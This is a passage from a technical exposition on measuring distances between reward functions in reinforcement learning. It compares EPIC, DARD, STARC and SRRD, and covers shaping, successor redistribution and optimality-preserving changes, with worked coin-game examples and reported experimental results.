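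In the environment with 32 states, only 96 of the 4,096 dimensions affect how the reward ranks policies. Rescaling reduces this a little further, since only direction within the 96 dimensions matters, not length. EPIC removes the 32 dimensions of shaping and compares rewards over the remaining 4,064, of which 3,968 have no effect on the ranking. The share of dimensions that affect the ranking is (|A| − 1)/(|S||A|), so for a fixed number of actions it is inversely proportional to the number of states.

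The line segment of shaped copies in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* covers only one direction in which the reward can change without changing how it ranks policies. When the dynamics are known, the larger environment usually has 4,001 independent directions in which a small change preserves the ranking. Shaping and redistribution account for 4,000 of them, and rescaling accounts for the other one.

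These numbers measure how much freedom there is, not how far two learned rewards differ in the harmless directions. If a learning method produces rewards that barely depend on the next state, redistribution contributes little to the distance between them, even though it has 3,968 dimensions. If the method fits each transition separately from noisy data, most of the error could lie in those dimensions. In a deterministic environment, each action has only one possible outcome, so the average fixes that outcome's reward, and redistribution can change only the rewards of impossible transitions.

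### One representative for each ranking

To compare rewards by their rankings, one needs a canonical representative that stays the same under both shaping and redistribution. Skalse and colleagues give a simple formula, which they call Value-Adjusted Levelling:

c(R)(s,a,s') = E[R(s,a,S') − V(s) + γV(S')].

Here S' is a random next state drawn from the true dynamics for s and a, and V(s) is the expected return from s under one fixed policy and the reward R. The user can choose any policy but must use the same one for every reward. The right side doesn't depend on the next state s', so the representative gives the same reward whichever state the action leads to.

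Averaging over S' removes redistribution, which by definition can't change that average and so also leaves V unchanged. The formula also removes shaping. If R changes by γΦ(s') − Φ(s), the average reward changes by γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s). V(s) falls by Φ(s), so −V(s) rises by Φ(s), and the last term changes by −γE[Φ(S')]. These three changes add up to zero. The representative belongs to the same class as R because the formula amounts to shaping R with the potential V and then averaging over next states.

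A convenient policy for the coin game is to bet half the time. Under reward A, it earns 0.4 per step on average, so V is 4 from both states. The formula gives 0.5 − 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 0.1 for a bet and 0.3 − 4 + 0.9 × 4 = −0.1 for cash. The next table also shows the results for the other rewards.

| Reward | V(H) | V(T) | Bet, after H | Cash, after H | Bet, after T | Cash, after T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
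| A | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| A after shaping | 3 | 4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| C | 4.225 | 4.275 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

EPIC's representatives of A and B assign a reward of 0.6 to one outcome of a bet and −0.4 to the other. The average is 0.1 for both, so in this game the two methods differ only in that Value-Adjusted Levelling averages over the outcomes.

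Each number in the table is the action's advantage, which is the expected return from taking that action once and then following the fixed policy, minus the expected return from following the fixed policy throughout. A different fixed policy gives a different representative. For example, if the fixed policy always bets, A is 0 for a bet and −0.2 for cash.

Every distance in the Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) family is computed in three steps. First, a linear function replaces each reward with a representative of this kind. Second, one divides the representative by its size, using any norm (a measure of the size of a vector), to remove differences in scale. A zero representative, which occurs exactly when all policies tie, stays zero. Third, one measures the distance between the two results with a norm or with any metric that stays within constant factors of a norm.

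A STARC distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies alike. These distances also bound worst-case regret from above and below, and Skalse and Abate show that any distance with such bounds must be zero for exactly the same pairs of rewards. The view therefore has support beyond intuition, because anyone who wants a distance that tracks worst-case regret in a known environment has to treat rewards that rank all policies alike as the same.

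The distance between A and B is therefore zero. The distance between A and C can be put on EPIC's scale by dividing each representative by its Euclidean length and taking half the Euclidean distance between the results. This gives about 0.16, compared with 0.05 under EPIC. STARC reverses EPIC's order by putting B closer to A than C is, which fits how policies perform in this environment.

Computing the representative doesn't require an explicit table of the dynamics. Samples of next states are enough to estimate the average, and standard methods can estimate V from experience. The result is still specific to the environment that supplied the samples, so a representative computed for a fair coin would be wrong for a biased one.

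### Rewards that depend only on the state and action

Many reward functions do not depend on the next state, so an action earns the same reward however it turns out. Skalse and Abate examine the theorem when all rewards are of this type. Successor redistribution then disappears, because a reward that is the same for all next states equals its own average, so it can't change without changing the average. A and B both become D, which gives 0.5 for a bet and 0.3 for cash.

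Ordinary shaping almost disappears as well. The term γΦ(s') − Φ(s) depends on the next state unless Φ is constant, so only the addition of a constant keeps the reward within the type. But one can shape with any potential and then average the result over next states. The combined change keeps the reward within the type and preserves the ranking:

R(s,a) + γE[Φ(S')] − Φ(s).

This is the only freedom that remains besides rescaling. A reward now has |S||A| dimensions. Shaping still accounts for |S| of them, and the other |S|(|A| − 1) affect the ranking. In the environment with 32 states, the 4,096 dimensions fall to 128, of which 32 are shaping and 96 affect the ranking. Earlier studies of ambiguity often assumed rewards that depend only on states, or only on states and actions. Skalse and Abate argue that letting rewards also depend on the next state reveals structure that these studies could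 not capture.

Restricting rewards further, to functions of the current state alone, also removes some differences that matter. In the larger environment, such rewards span only 32 dimensions, too few to produce every ranking of policies. In the coin game, the agent can't influence the next throw, so all policies tie under every such reward.

Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano (2026), in *On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, study the same form of shaping for a different purpose. Reward-balancing methods, which Mustafin and collaborators introduced, change a reward step by step until an agent can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Each step adds γE[δ(S')] − δ(s) to the reward, for some function δ of states. This lowers the value of each state by δ(s) under every policy and leaves all advantages unchanged.

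Baroncini and colleagues prove that rewards reachable from each other in this way form classes of |S| dimensions, which matches the count for shaping. They also show that each class contains exactly one reward in normal form, where the best action in every state has reward 0 and no action has a higher reward. The normal form of A is 0 for a bet and −0.2 for cash. For C it is 0 for a bet, −0.2 for cash after H and −0.1 for cash after T.

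These classes are narrower than the ranking classes because they separate rewards that differ only in scale. Doubling A gives a reward whose normal form has −0.4 for cash, so it belongs to another class, although the two rewards rank all policies alike. Merging the classes whose normal forms are positive multiples of each other gives the ranking classes for rewards of this type.

The normal form can't serve as the representative in a STARC distance, however, because it isn't linear. The negative of A, which makes cash the better choice, has a normal form of −0.2 for a bet and 0 for cash. If the normal form were linear, this would instead be the negative of A's normal form, which is 0 for a bet and 0.2 for cash. The normal form isn't linear because it uses each reward's own best policy, whereas Value-Adjusted Levelling uses one fixed policy for all rewards.

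A shaping term that depends on transitions is harmless under any dynamics, but averaging over next states to remove them from the reward leaves a term that is harmless only under the dynamics used for the average. For example, suppose the game changes so that betting throws the coin and cashing leaves it as it lies. The table gives the bonuses for two coins when we shape with Φ(H) = 1 and Φ(T) = 0, then average over next states.

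| Bonus for | Coin lands H 50% of the time | Coin lands H 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| bet, after H | −0.55 | −0.28 |
| cash, after H | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| bet, after T | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| cash, after T | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a reward gives 0.1 for a bet and 0 for cash, so betting is best with either coin. A designer adds the bonuses for the fair coin, but the agent then plays with the coin that lands H 80 per cent of the time. Each bet now gives 0.27 less than it would with the correct bonuses for that coin. This is equivalent to a reward of −0.17 for a bet and 0 for cash, so the agent should always cash. If the designer had used a bonus of the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s), betting would still be best with both coins.

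## The view that transitions which never occur should be ignored

Successor redistribution allows any change to the reward of an impossible transition. One can accept these changes but reject the rest of successor redistribution. On this view, a comparison should ignore the rewards of transitions that never occur, but rewards A and B still differ, because a bet sometimes lands H and sometimes lands T. The main argument for the view is that learned rewards have arbitrary values wherever the learner had no data.

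### Impossible transitions and unreachable states

Impossible transitions and transitions out of unreachable states need different treatment. Suppose the coin game has a third state, E, in which the coin stands on its edge. No throw produces E, and the game never starts there. From E, the agent could bet or cash as usual, and the next throw would land H or T. With E, the game has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 transitions.

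| Transitions | Number | Possible? | Reachable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| From H or T to H or T | 8 | yes | yes |
| From any state to E | 6 | no | no |
| From E to H or T | 4 | yes | no |

Successor redistribution can freely change the six rewards for moves into E. For moves out of E, it can raise the reward for one outcome of an action only by lowering the reward for the other. Suppose a designer raises the reward for choosing cash in E by 1, whichever side comes up next. This isn't a redistribution, because the average reward for cash in E goes up. Shaping can't produce it either, because shaping would change the average for a bet in E by the same amount. Yet no policy's expected return changes, because no policy reaches E. The theorem about policy rankings doesn't cover this case, since it assumes every state is reachable.

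Unreachable states therefore need a separate step, either deletion or masking. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues define masking as any change to the rewards of a chosen set of transitions that leaves all other rewards unchanged. Masking impossible transitions is a special case of successor redistribution, but masking the transitions out of E is not.

Whether a transition is impossible depends only on the dynamics, but whether a state is reachable also depends on the starting states. If someone began the game by balancing the coin on its edge, the four rewards for moves out of E would start to matter, while the six for moves into E would still have no effect. The order of the steps also matters if a policy counts as optimal only when it takes the best action in every state. Raising the reward for cash in E to 1.3 makes cash the best action there, so the optimal policies change by this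 definition unless one deletes E first.

### What data can reveal about them

Demonstrations carry no information about states that no demonstrator reaches. A softmax policy takes every action with positive probability, so unlimited recordings of it show its choices in every reachable state. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that these recordings determine the reward only up to potential shaping, successor redistribution, and arbitrary changes to the rewards of unreachable transitions. Knowing the policy itself would remove the last of these ambiguities.

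Recordings of an optimal policy leave more of the reward undetermined, because such a policy may avoid states that it could reach. The rewards in those states can vary widely, but within limits. Suppose the agent in the coin game can also leave for a room where it collects x at every step for ever. Leaving gives a one-time reward of l. With γ = 0.9, the return from leaving is l + 9x, while always betting returns 5. If a demonstrator always bets, but would sometimes leave if leaving were equally good, then l + 9x must be less than 5. The reward in the room could be 1 per step, but only if l is below −4. If no action led to the room, x could be any number. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues therefore allow masking unreachable transitions here, but not masking everything outside the states that the demonstrator visits.

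Comparisons between recordings can reveal more, depending on where the recordings start. If people compare fragments of behaviour of any length, starting in any state, and their errors follow a known softmax rule, unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible transition, including those out of E, but not the rewards of impossible transitions. If people compare only whole runs from real starting states, the comparisons also cannot determine the rewards of transitions out of E, or any shaping whose potential is the same in all starting states.

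None of these sources determines the reward of an impossible transition, even with unlimited data. The learned reward there comes from the learning method, for example from how a neural network extrapolates.

### How DARD uses the dynamics

EPIC relies heavily on rewards for transitions that cannot happen, because it samples next states without regard to the dynamics. In a ten-by-ten grid where an agent moves one cell at a time, there are 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and at most 400 can happen. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. A learned reward for that event is probably wrong, since no similar event occurred in training. They accept that someone who knows nothing about the dynamics could justifiably treat two rewards as different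 even if they disagree only on such events. Their method, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), is for cases where the dynamics are known and unlikely to change much between learning and use.

DARD replaces each reward function R by

C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S'') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S',A,S'')].

Here A is a random action, S' is a next state that the dynamics produce from s, and S'' is one that they produce from s'. The formula has the same four parts as EPIC's, but its next states follow the dynamics. Shaping cancels much as it does in EPIC. If m(s) is the average potential of the states that follow s, adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward changes the four parts by γΦ(s') − Φ(s), γ²m(s') − γΦ(s'), Φ(s) − γm(s) and γm(s) − γ²m(s'), which sum to zero. DARD then compares the resulting rewards by their correlation, as EPIC does.

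The last part still includes some impossible transitions, because the dynamics may not allow a transition from a successor of s to a successor of s'. Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that these transitions are much closer to real ones than EPIC's are.

In the coin game, DARD gives the same distance between A and B as EPIC, about 0.96. The next throw is H or T with equal probability whatever the agent does, so drawing next states from the dynamics is the same as drawing them uniformly. DARD uses the dynamics to choose which transitions enter the averages, but it never averages R(s,a,s') over the outcomes of the action. If the coin lands H 60 per cent of the time and the sample contains outcomes in that proportion, the distance is still about 0.96, although A and B rank all policies alike.

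### Where DARD predicts performance better than EPIC

Wulfe and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers towards a goal while avoiding other balls. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. They measured each reward function's distance from the true reward, trained a policy on that function, and scored the policy by the true reward. They averaged the results over five complete repetitions.

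Two of the five reward functions were hand-made, one a shaped copy of the true reward and the other the same copy with random noise on impossible transitions. Neural networks learned the other three. One learned from the shaped rewards of real transitions, and another from simulated preferences between runs. The third learned from randomly paired states, which match the transitions that EPIC uses. The table gives distances over transitions sampled with random actions.

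| Reward function | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped copy | 0.000 | 0.000 | 12.0 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 78.4 |
| Shaped copy with noise | 0.000 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0.000 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Learned, random pairs | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Learned, real transitions | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
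| Learned from preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

Policies trained on the true reward scored 9.6 and 82.4. The noisy copy trains equally good policies, yet EPIC puts it far from the true reward. The same happens with the network trained on real transitions, but not with the one trained on random pairs. This is good evidence that the large distances come from untrained parts of the reward function. In Bouncing Balls, EPIC's 0.690 is worse than the 0.642 from a plain correlation that doesn't remove shaping.

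In Reacher, EPIC puts the preference-trained reward slightly closer to the true reward (0.165) than the reward trained on real transitions (0.182), although the preference-trained reward produces a far worse policy, which scores 32.8 against 82.3. The two distances differ by only about one and a half standard errors, so EPIC barely distinguishes the rewards. DARD ranks them correctly and by a clearer margin, but its distances of 0.064 and 0.050 are still too close to suggest such a large difference between the policies.

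In Bouncing Balls, the networks' inputs included features, such as the squared distance that other balls had moved, that were chosen to cause errors on impossible transitions. The size of EPIC's failure there therefore reflects a deliberately hard case. The Reacher networks had no such features, and the gap between the methods was smaller.

DARD did worse in Point Maze, an environment from the EPIC paper. For a network trained on the true reward, DARD gave a distance of 0.195 with random actions and 0.480 with an expert's actions, while EPIC gave 0.015 and 0.034. Wulfe and colleagues explain that DARD compares each transition with its neighbours. When the time steps are short and the reward changes smoothly, neighbouring rewards are almost equal, so subtracting them leaves little except the network's errors. Making each time step five times longer reduced DARD's distances to 0.016 and 0.048.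 The true reward in Point Maze also doesn't depend on the next state, so the learned rewards depended little on it, and the impossible transitions that EPIC includes did little harm.

DARD needs a model of the dynamics, and errors in that model can make its distances too large or too small. They can't make rewards that differ only by shaping look different, because the shaping terms cancel under any model. However, a model that produces impossible transitions can make two rewards look different even if they agree on every possible transition. A model that leaves out rare events can make different rewards look alike. The paper's example is a driving model that never produces collisions, used to compare two rewards that differ only in how they treat collisions. The error disappears if the sample of transitions contains collisions. In the experiments, models learned from data gave nearly the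 same distances as accurate ones, except in Reacher with an expert's actions, where the learned models made the distances smaller.

### Whether impossible transitions still affect DARD

In *STARC*, Skalse and colleagues criticise DARD for failing to ignore impossible transitions. Their example has three states in a cycle, and both actions always lead to the next state. Two rewards are 0 on every possible transition, but on impossible transitions one gives 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. Every policy has a return of 0 under both rewards, yet the DARD distance between them is positive. With uniform sampling over all 18 transitions and γ = 0.9, the distance is about 0.998, almost the maximum.

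This result depends on how one samples the transitions. Skalse and colleagues draw the current and next states independently when they compute the correlation, so two thirds of the transitions they sample are impossible. The definition by Wulfe and colleagues allows any distribution over transitions, and in their experiments they sampled transitions by running policies in the environment. If the sample contains only possible transitions, all the transformed rewards in the cycle are 0, so their correlation and the distance are undefined. The same thing happened with small samples from Bouncing Balls, in which every reward was often zero.

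If both rewards assign the same nonzero value to some possible transitions of the cycle, such as 1 for one action in one state, the distance is defined and equals 0. In the cycle, the only successor of s is s', so the last part of DARD's formula involves only possible transitions. In this example, the objection therefore applies to the sampling and not to the formula.

The formula itself causes trouble when an agent can move to different states. Suppose action 1 leads from state F to X and action 2 leads from F to Y, and the agent then stays where it is for ever. Reward G₁ gives 1 for moving from F to X and 0 for everything else. Reward G₂ is the same except that it gives 3 for moving from Y to X, which never happens. For the move from F to X, the last term of the formula averages the rewards for moving to X from a random successor of F, which may be Y. With random actions and γ = 0.9, the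 transformed rewards are as follows.

| Possible transition | G₁ transformed | G₂ transformed |
|---|---|---|
| F to X | 0.5 | −0.85 |
| F to Y | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Staying in X or Y | 0 | 0 |

Sampling the six possible combinations of state and action equally often gives a DARD distance of about 0.81 between G₁ and G₂, although they are equal on every possible transition. Sampling only possible transitions is therefore not enough to make DARD ignore the impossible ones.

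The fork also shows that a reward and its DARD transform don't always rank policies alike, a question Skalse and colleagues leave open. Under G₂ it is best to go to X, but under its transform it is best to go to Y. This happens because the last part of the formula depends on s and s' together, which a shaping term can't do, so the transform is generally not a shaped copy of the original reward. Skalse and colleagues also point out that applying the transform twice may give a different result from applying it once.

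They also say it is unclear whether two rewards with the same transform must differ only by shaping. For finitely many states and γ below 1, a short argument shows that they must. The transformation is linear, so it is enough to find the rewards that it turns into zero on all transitions, possible or not. Let M(s) be the average reward for a random action in s. Any such reward satisfies

R(s,a,s') = M(s) − γM(s') + γE[R(S',A,S'')].

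The right side doesn't depend on a. Substituting the equation into its own last term again and again leaves

R(s,a,s') = V(s) − γV(s'),

where V(s) is the expected return from s under random actions. This is shaping with potential −V. So if the sample covers every transition, DARD and EPIC treat the same pairs as equivalent. They differ in how far apart they put the others.

This also bears on the complaint that DARD has no regret bound. If two linear transformations of finitely many numbers remove exactly the same differences, the distances based on them are within constant factors of each other, so EPIC's bound carries over to DARD with a different constant. This works only if the sample also covers impossible transitions, which DARD was designed to avoid.

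*STARC*, by Skalse and colleagues, also measured how well several distances predict regret in random environments. EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.778 and DARD's was 0.782. This comparison does little to test DARD's main advantage, because the rewards were random functions rather than trained networks and states were sampled uniformly.

The same experiment suggests that impossible transitions can also be ignored by weighting each transition by its probability when measuring size and distance. With these weights, but not without them, a method that removed only shaping, using the values of a fixed policy, could perform as well as one that also removed successor redistribution. The researchers suggest that giving impossible transitions no weight, and unlikely ones little, may in practice resemble removing redistribution. The weighting doesn't help with A and B, whose distance stays at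 0.96, because every transition in the coin game is equally likely under random actions.

### When the sample is small

DARD assumes one can look up the reward of any transition in its formula. Often there is only a recorded set of transitions with their rewards, and many transitions will be missing from it, either because they are impossible or because nobody has collected enough data. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) study what happens to shaping in that case in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*.

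EPIC's usual estimate adds up the rewards in the sample but divides by the number that a complete set would contain. Missing transitions therefore count as zeros, and part of the shaping survives. If the sample contains a fraction f of the transitions needed from every state, what remains is

(1 − f)(γΦ(s') − Φ(s)),

plus a constant that the correlation ignores. In the ten-by-ten grid, the formula needs 400 transitions from each state and the sample can contain at most 4, so about 99 per cent of the shaping remains. The researchers illustrate the effect with eight states and rewards that consist of a constant and random shaping. The canonical value of any transition should then always be 0. In 1,000 simulations it was, when no transitions were missing. With a third of them missing, the standard deviation was 2.84, and with 77 per cent missing it was 7.36.

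Their remedy, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), starts from DARD's idea of using real successors. It replaces DARD's last part by an average over all the transitions in the sample, which avoids moves from a successor of s to a successor of s'. This change alone would leave the shaping term

E[γ²Φ(S₁) − γ²Φ(S₄) + γΦ(S₃) − γΦ(S₂)],

where S₁ is a successor of s', S₂ is a successor of s, S₃ is any starting state of a sampled transition, and S₄ is a successor of S₃. SRRD adds four more averages, which are the rewards for moving on from each of these states, with signs and discounts that cancel the four potentials. The moves end in successors of S₁ or S₂, arranged so that the new potentials cancel as well. Six of the eight parts of the formula use transitions that follow the dynamics. The other two, from S₃ to successors of S₂ and from S₄ to successors of S₁, may include impossible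 moves. But the sample will usually contain some of the transitions they need, since every non-terminal S₂ is also an S₃ and every S₁ is also an S₄.

Nyanhongo and colleagues support the design by bounding the leftover shaping relative to the size of the reward. Let M be the largest absolute value of the potential and Z the largest absolute value of the unshaped reward. If the only missing transitions are those that don't follow the dynamics, the bound is M/Z for EPIC, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/(3Z) for SRRD.

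These figures exaggerate the difference. The leftover shaping is at most 2M for all three methods. The bounds differ because each is 2M divided by the largest value the canonical reward could have, which is Z times the number of parts that remain. That number is two for EPIC, three for DARD and six for SRRD. Adding more averages doesn't necessarily make the canonical reward larger, since their signs differ. A better reason to expect an improvement is that SRRD's leftover term averages potentials over states further ahead, and these averages probably vary less from one transition to another.

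The first experiment compared a reward with a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was 0. It used a 20 × 20 grid and a version of Bouncing Balls of the same size. The shaping was between one and five times as large as the reward, and the samples came from 1 to 2,000 runs of a random policy. SRRD approached 0 with fewer transitions than DARD, and DARD generally did better than EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the sample never covered 10 per cent of all transitions, and EPIC did hardly better than a plain correlation. The experiment measures how well each method removes shaping, but not whether it can tell different rewards apart.

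The second experiment addressed that question. The researchers generated reward functions from the behaviour of different agents in seven settings, including the game StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records. They then identified the agent behind each reward function from the nearest labelled reward functions. Four ways of producing rewards in each setting gave 28 comparisons. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of them and than DARD in 24. Average accuracy was 67.3 per cent for a plain correlation, 69.9 for EPIC, 70.0 for DARD and 73.6 for SRRD. DARD's use of the dynamics therefore brought almost no gain over EPIC in this task, and the gain from SRRD was modest.

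STARC distances ignore impossible transitions without any of these corrections. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that the usual STARC representative requires the value of every state under a policy, which takes too much computation in large environments for a quick comparison. STARC doesn't need to search for a good policy, but it still has to estimate long-run returns. SRRD uses only single steps, but it does not remove successor redistribution. In the coin game its four extra averages cancel, so it also puts A and B at a distance of 0.96.

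## The view that only the resulting policy matters

EPIC and STARC both assign a positive distance between rewards A and C, although always betting is the optimal policy under both. Someone who needs a reward function only to compute the optimal policy for one known environment doesn't care how A and C rank the other policies. For this purpose, two rewards are equivalent when they have the same optimal policies.

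### A reward as a means to a policy

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), use it for tasks such as driving, where it is hard to specify the trade-offs between different aims. They assume that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. They show that their algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, even though it may never recover the expert's reward. They use the learned reward only to find this policy, but they still measure the policy's performance by the expert's unknown reward.

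Skalse and Abate (2023) distinguish imitating a demonstrator from understanding the demonstrator's real intentions, and only the second requires the learned reward to match those intentions. Parr (2024) makes a similar distinction in the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*. Learning from behaviour makes sense when the goal is a behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, where it is hard to say what the rider is optimising. It is less obviously sensible in finance, where rewards and costs are real quantities.

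A reward is also easier to learn from data if it only has to give the right optimal policies. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues show that, in a fixed environment, most common sources of data contain enough information to compute an optimal policy. The main exception is error-free human comparisons, which show which outcome is better but not by how much. Suppose people compare only single steps of the coin game under reward A. They rank a bet landing H above cash, and cash above a bet landing T. Lowering the reward for a bet landing H from 1 to 0.5 keeps this order, but a bet then earns 0.25 on average and cash becomes the best action.

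### Optimality-preserving changes

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues describe all the changes that keep the same optimal actions by using a function Ψ, which assigns a number to each state. For fixed dynamics and a fixed discount rate, R₂ is an optimality-preserving change of R₁ if some Ψ satisfies

E[R₂(s,a,S') + γΨ(S')] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state s and action a, with equality exactly when a is an optimal action in s under R₁. The average is over next states S' drawn from the dynamics.

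Ψ takes the place of the optimal value function, which gives the best expected return from each state. The left side is the expected return from taking a once, if each next state is worth Ψ. Each part of the condition has a purpose:

- **The inequality** means that no action is worth more than Ψ(s).
- **Equality for the optimal actions** means that at least one action in every state is worth exactly Ψ(s). Ψ(s) is then the largest value of the left side over all actions. Only one function has this property when γ is below 1, and it is the optimal value function of R₂.
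- **Strict inequality for all other actions** stops them from becoming optimal. Without it, a reward of 0 everywhere would be an optimality-preserving change of every reward, with Ψ = 0.

R₁ enters the condition only through its optimal actions, so its size and its values have no influence on R₂. Rearranging the condition gives a recipe for R₂. Its average reward must be

Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(S')] − L(s,a),

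where the loss L(s,a) is 0 for the optimal actions and positive for the others. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) splits the reward in the same way for tasks with a fixed number of steps, into a loss for the actions that the expert avoids and shaping by the value function. Shaping and successor redistribution leave the losses as they are, and rescaling multiplies them all by the same constant. An optimality-preserving change can choose each loss separately.

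In the coin game with a fair coin, let Ψ(H) = 2 and Ψ(T) = 0, so γE[Ψ(S')] = 0.9. Betting is optimal under reward A, so its loss is zero. The losses for cash can be any positive numbers, such as 0.7 after H and 0.01 after T.

| Action | Ψ(s) | γE[Ψ(S')] | Loss | New average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bet, after H | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 1.1 |
| cash, after H | 2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| bet, after T | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
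| cash, after T | 0 | 0.9 | 0.01 | −0.91 |

Always betting is still the only optimal policy. If a fair throw decides the first state, the policy that bets only after H now has an expected return of 0.95, and the policy that bets only after T has −2.5. Under A, both have a return of 4.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove that the set of optimal policies determines the reward exactly up to optimality-preserving changes. A single optimal policy gives the same information if it takes every optimal action with positive probability. This condition matters when actions tie, because a demonstrator who always takes one of two equally good actions behaves the same as one for whom the other action is worse. An optimal policy does not determine the policy ranking, except in tiny cases such as one state with two actions, where knowing the best action determines the whole ranking. Skalse and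 Abate (2023) state this result without the exception.

When each state has only one optimal action, the class of equivalent rewards has as many dimensions as the space of all rewards. For each state, Ψ contributes one dimension and the losses contribute |A| − 1. Redistribution contributes the rest. In the environment with 32 states and 4 actions, the reward can change by a small enough amount in any of the 4,096 dimensions without changing the optimal policies, but in only 4,001 without changing the policy ranking.

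### Ng and Russell's inequalities

The study of this ambiguity goes back to *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), in which Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They considered rewards that depend only on the current state, which one can write as a vector R with one entry per state. Label the demonstrated action in every state a₁, and let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a. The policy is optimal exactly when

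(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every entry, for every other action a.

The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R equals R + γP_a₁R + γ²P_a₁²R + …, which is the value of each state under the demonstrated policy. The inequality therefore means that the demonstrated action leads, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives it from the rule that an optimal action maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The immediate reward cancels because it is the same for every action. Using the policy's value function as Ψ turns Ng and Russell's inequality into the condition above, except that other actions may also reach equality.

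This exception allows the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal. Ng and Russell call having so many solutions degeneracy, and they propose ways to pick one. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, they maximise the gap between the best action and the next best, limit the size of the rewards, and penalise large rewards to favour simple solutions. These rules select a convenient reward but give no evidence that the demonstrator has it. In the coin game, all policies tie under any reward that depends only on states, so every such reward is consistent with every policy.

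Later work often keeps the whole set, usually called the "feasible set". *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes it as all the objectives that the expert may be optimising. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes it as every reward for which no occupancy measure gives a higher return than the expert's. These rewards form a cone, so adding two of them or multiplying one by a positive number gives another reward in the set. That paper removes scale by considering only non-negative rewards that sum to 1.

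In the coin game, if x and y are the probabilities of betting after H and after T, the return under any reward has the form c + ux + vy, where c, u and v depend on the reward. Always betting is the only optimal policy when u and v are both positive, so the rewards that share this optimal policy form a cone covering a quarter of all directions (u, v). The rewards that rank all policies as A does lie in a single direction, where u and v are equal and positive.

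### Two rewards with the same best action

Suppose there is only one state, and the agent chooses left, middle or right at every step. Reward U gives 1 for left, 0.9 for middle and 0 for right. Reward W gives 1 for left, 0 for middle and 0.9 for right. Left is the best action under both.

With one state, EPIC's canonical form simply subtracts the average reward, which is 0.633 for both.

| Action | U − 0.633 | W − 0.633 | Product |
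|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.367 | 0.367 | 0.134 |
| middle | 0.267 | −0.633 | −0.169 |
| right | −0.633 | 0.267 | −0.169 |

The products sum to −0.203 and the squares in each column sum to 0.607, so the correlation is about −0.34 and the EPIC distance is about 0.82.

Averaging over next states reduced the distance between A and B, but it has no effect here because each action has only one possible outcome. Value-Adjusted Levelling, with a fixed policy that picks each action equally often, gives the same representatives as EPIC, so the STARC distance, measured as for A and C, is also about 0.82.

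The distance can be larger with more actions. Suppose there are 21 actions, one of which gets 1 under both rewards. The first reward gives almost 1 to ten of the others and 0 to the remaining ten, and the second reward swaps these values. The distance is then close to 0.98, although both rewards have the same best action.

### Why no linear representative works

EPIC, DARD and STARC all compute the representative of a reward with a linear function. No linear function C can remove optimality-preserving changes. If C gave U and W the same representative, it would also give that representative to 2U − W, because

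C(2U − W) = 2C(U) − C(W) = C(U).

The reward 2U − W gives 1 for left, 1.8 for middle and −0.9 for right, so middle is the best action. This reward is on the line through U and W but outside the class. A linear function that has the same value at U and W has that value along the whole line, including at 2U − W.

Removing scale afterwards doesn't help. The two representatives would only need to point in the same direction, so that C(U) = λC(W) for some positive λ. This implies that C(U − λW) = 0, which is also the representative of the zero reward. Every action is optimal under the zero reward, but U − λW gives 0.9 for middle and −0.9λ for right, so right is not optimal. C therefore gives the same representative to two rewards with different optimal actions.

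The same argument applies to any finite environment. If a linear method maps a reward K to 0 without merging rewards that have different optimal policies, then all actions must be optimal under K, as they are under the zero reward. K must then consist only of shaping and successor redistribution. If the method gives two rewards R₁ and R₂ the same representative after removing scale, then by linearity it maps R₁ − λR₂ to 0 for some positive λ. This difference also consists only of shaping and successor redistribution, so R₁ and R₂ rank all policies alike. A linear method with rescaling can therefore remove nothing beyond what STARC removes unless it merges rewards that have different optimal policies.

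### A representative that works, and its cost

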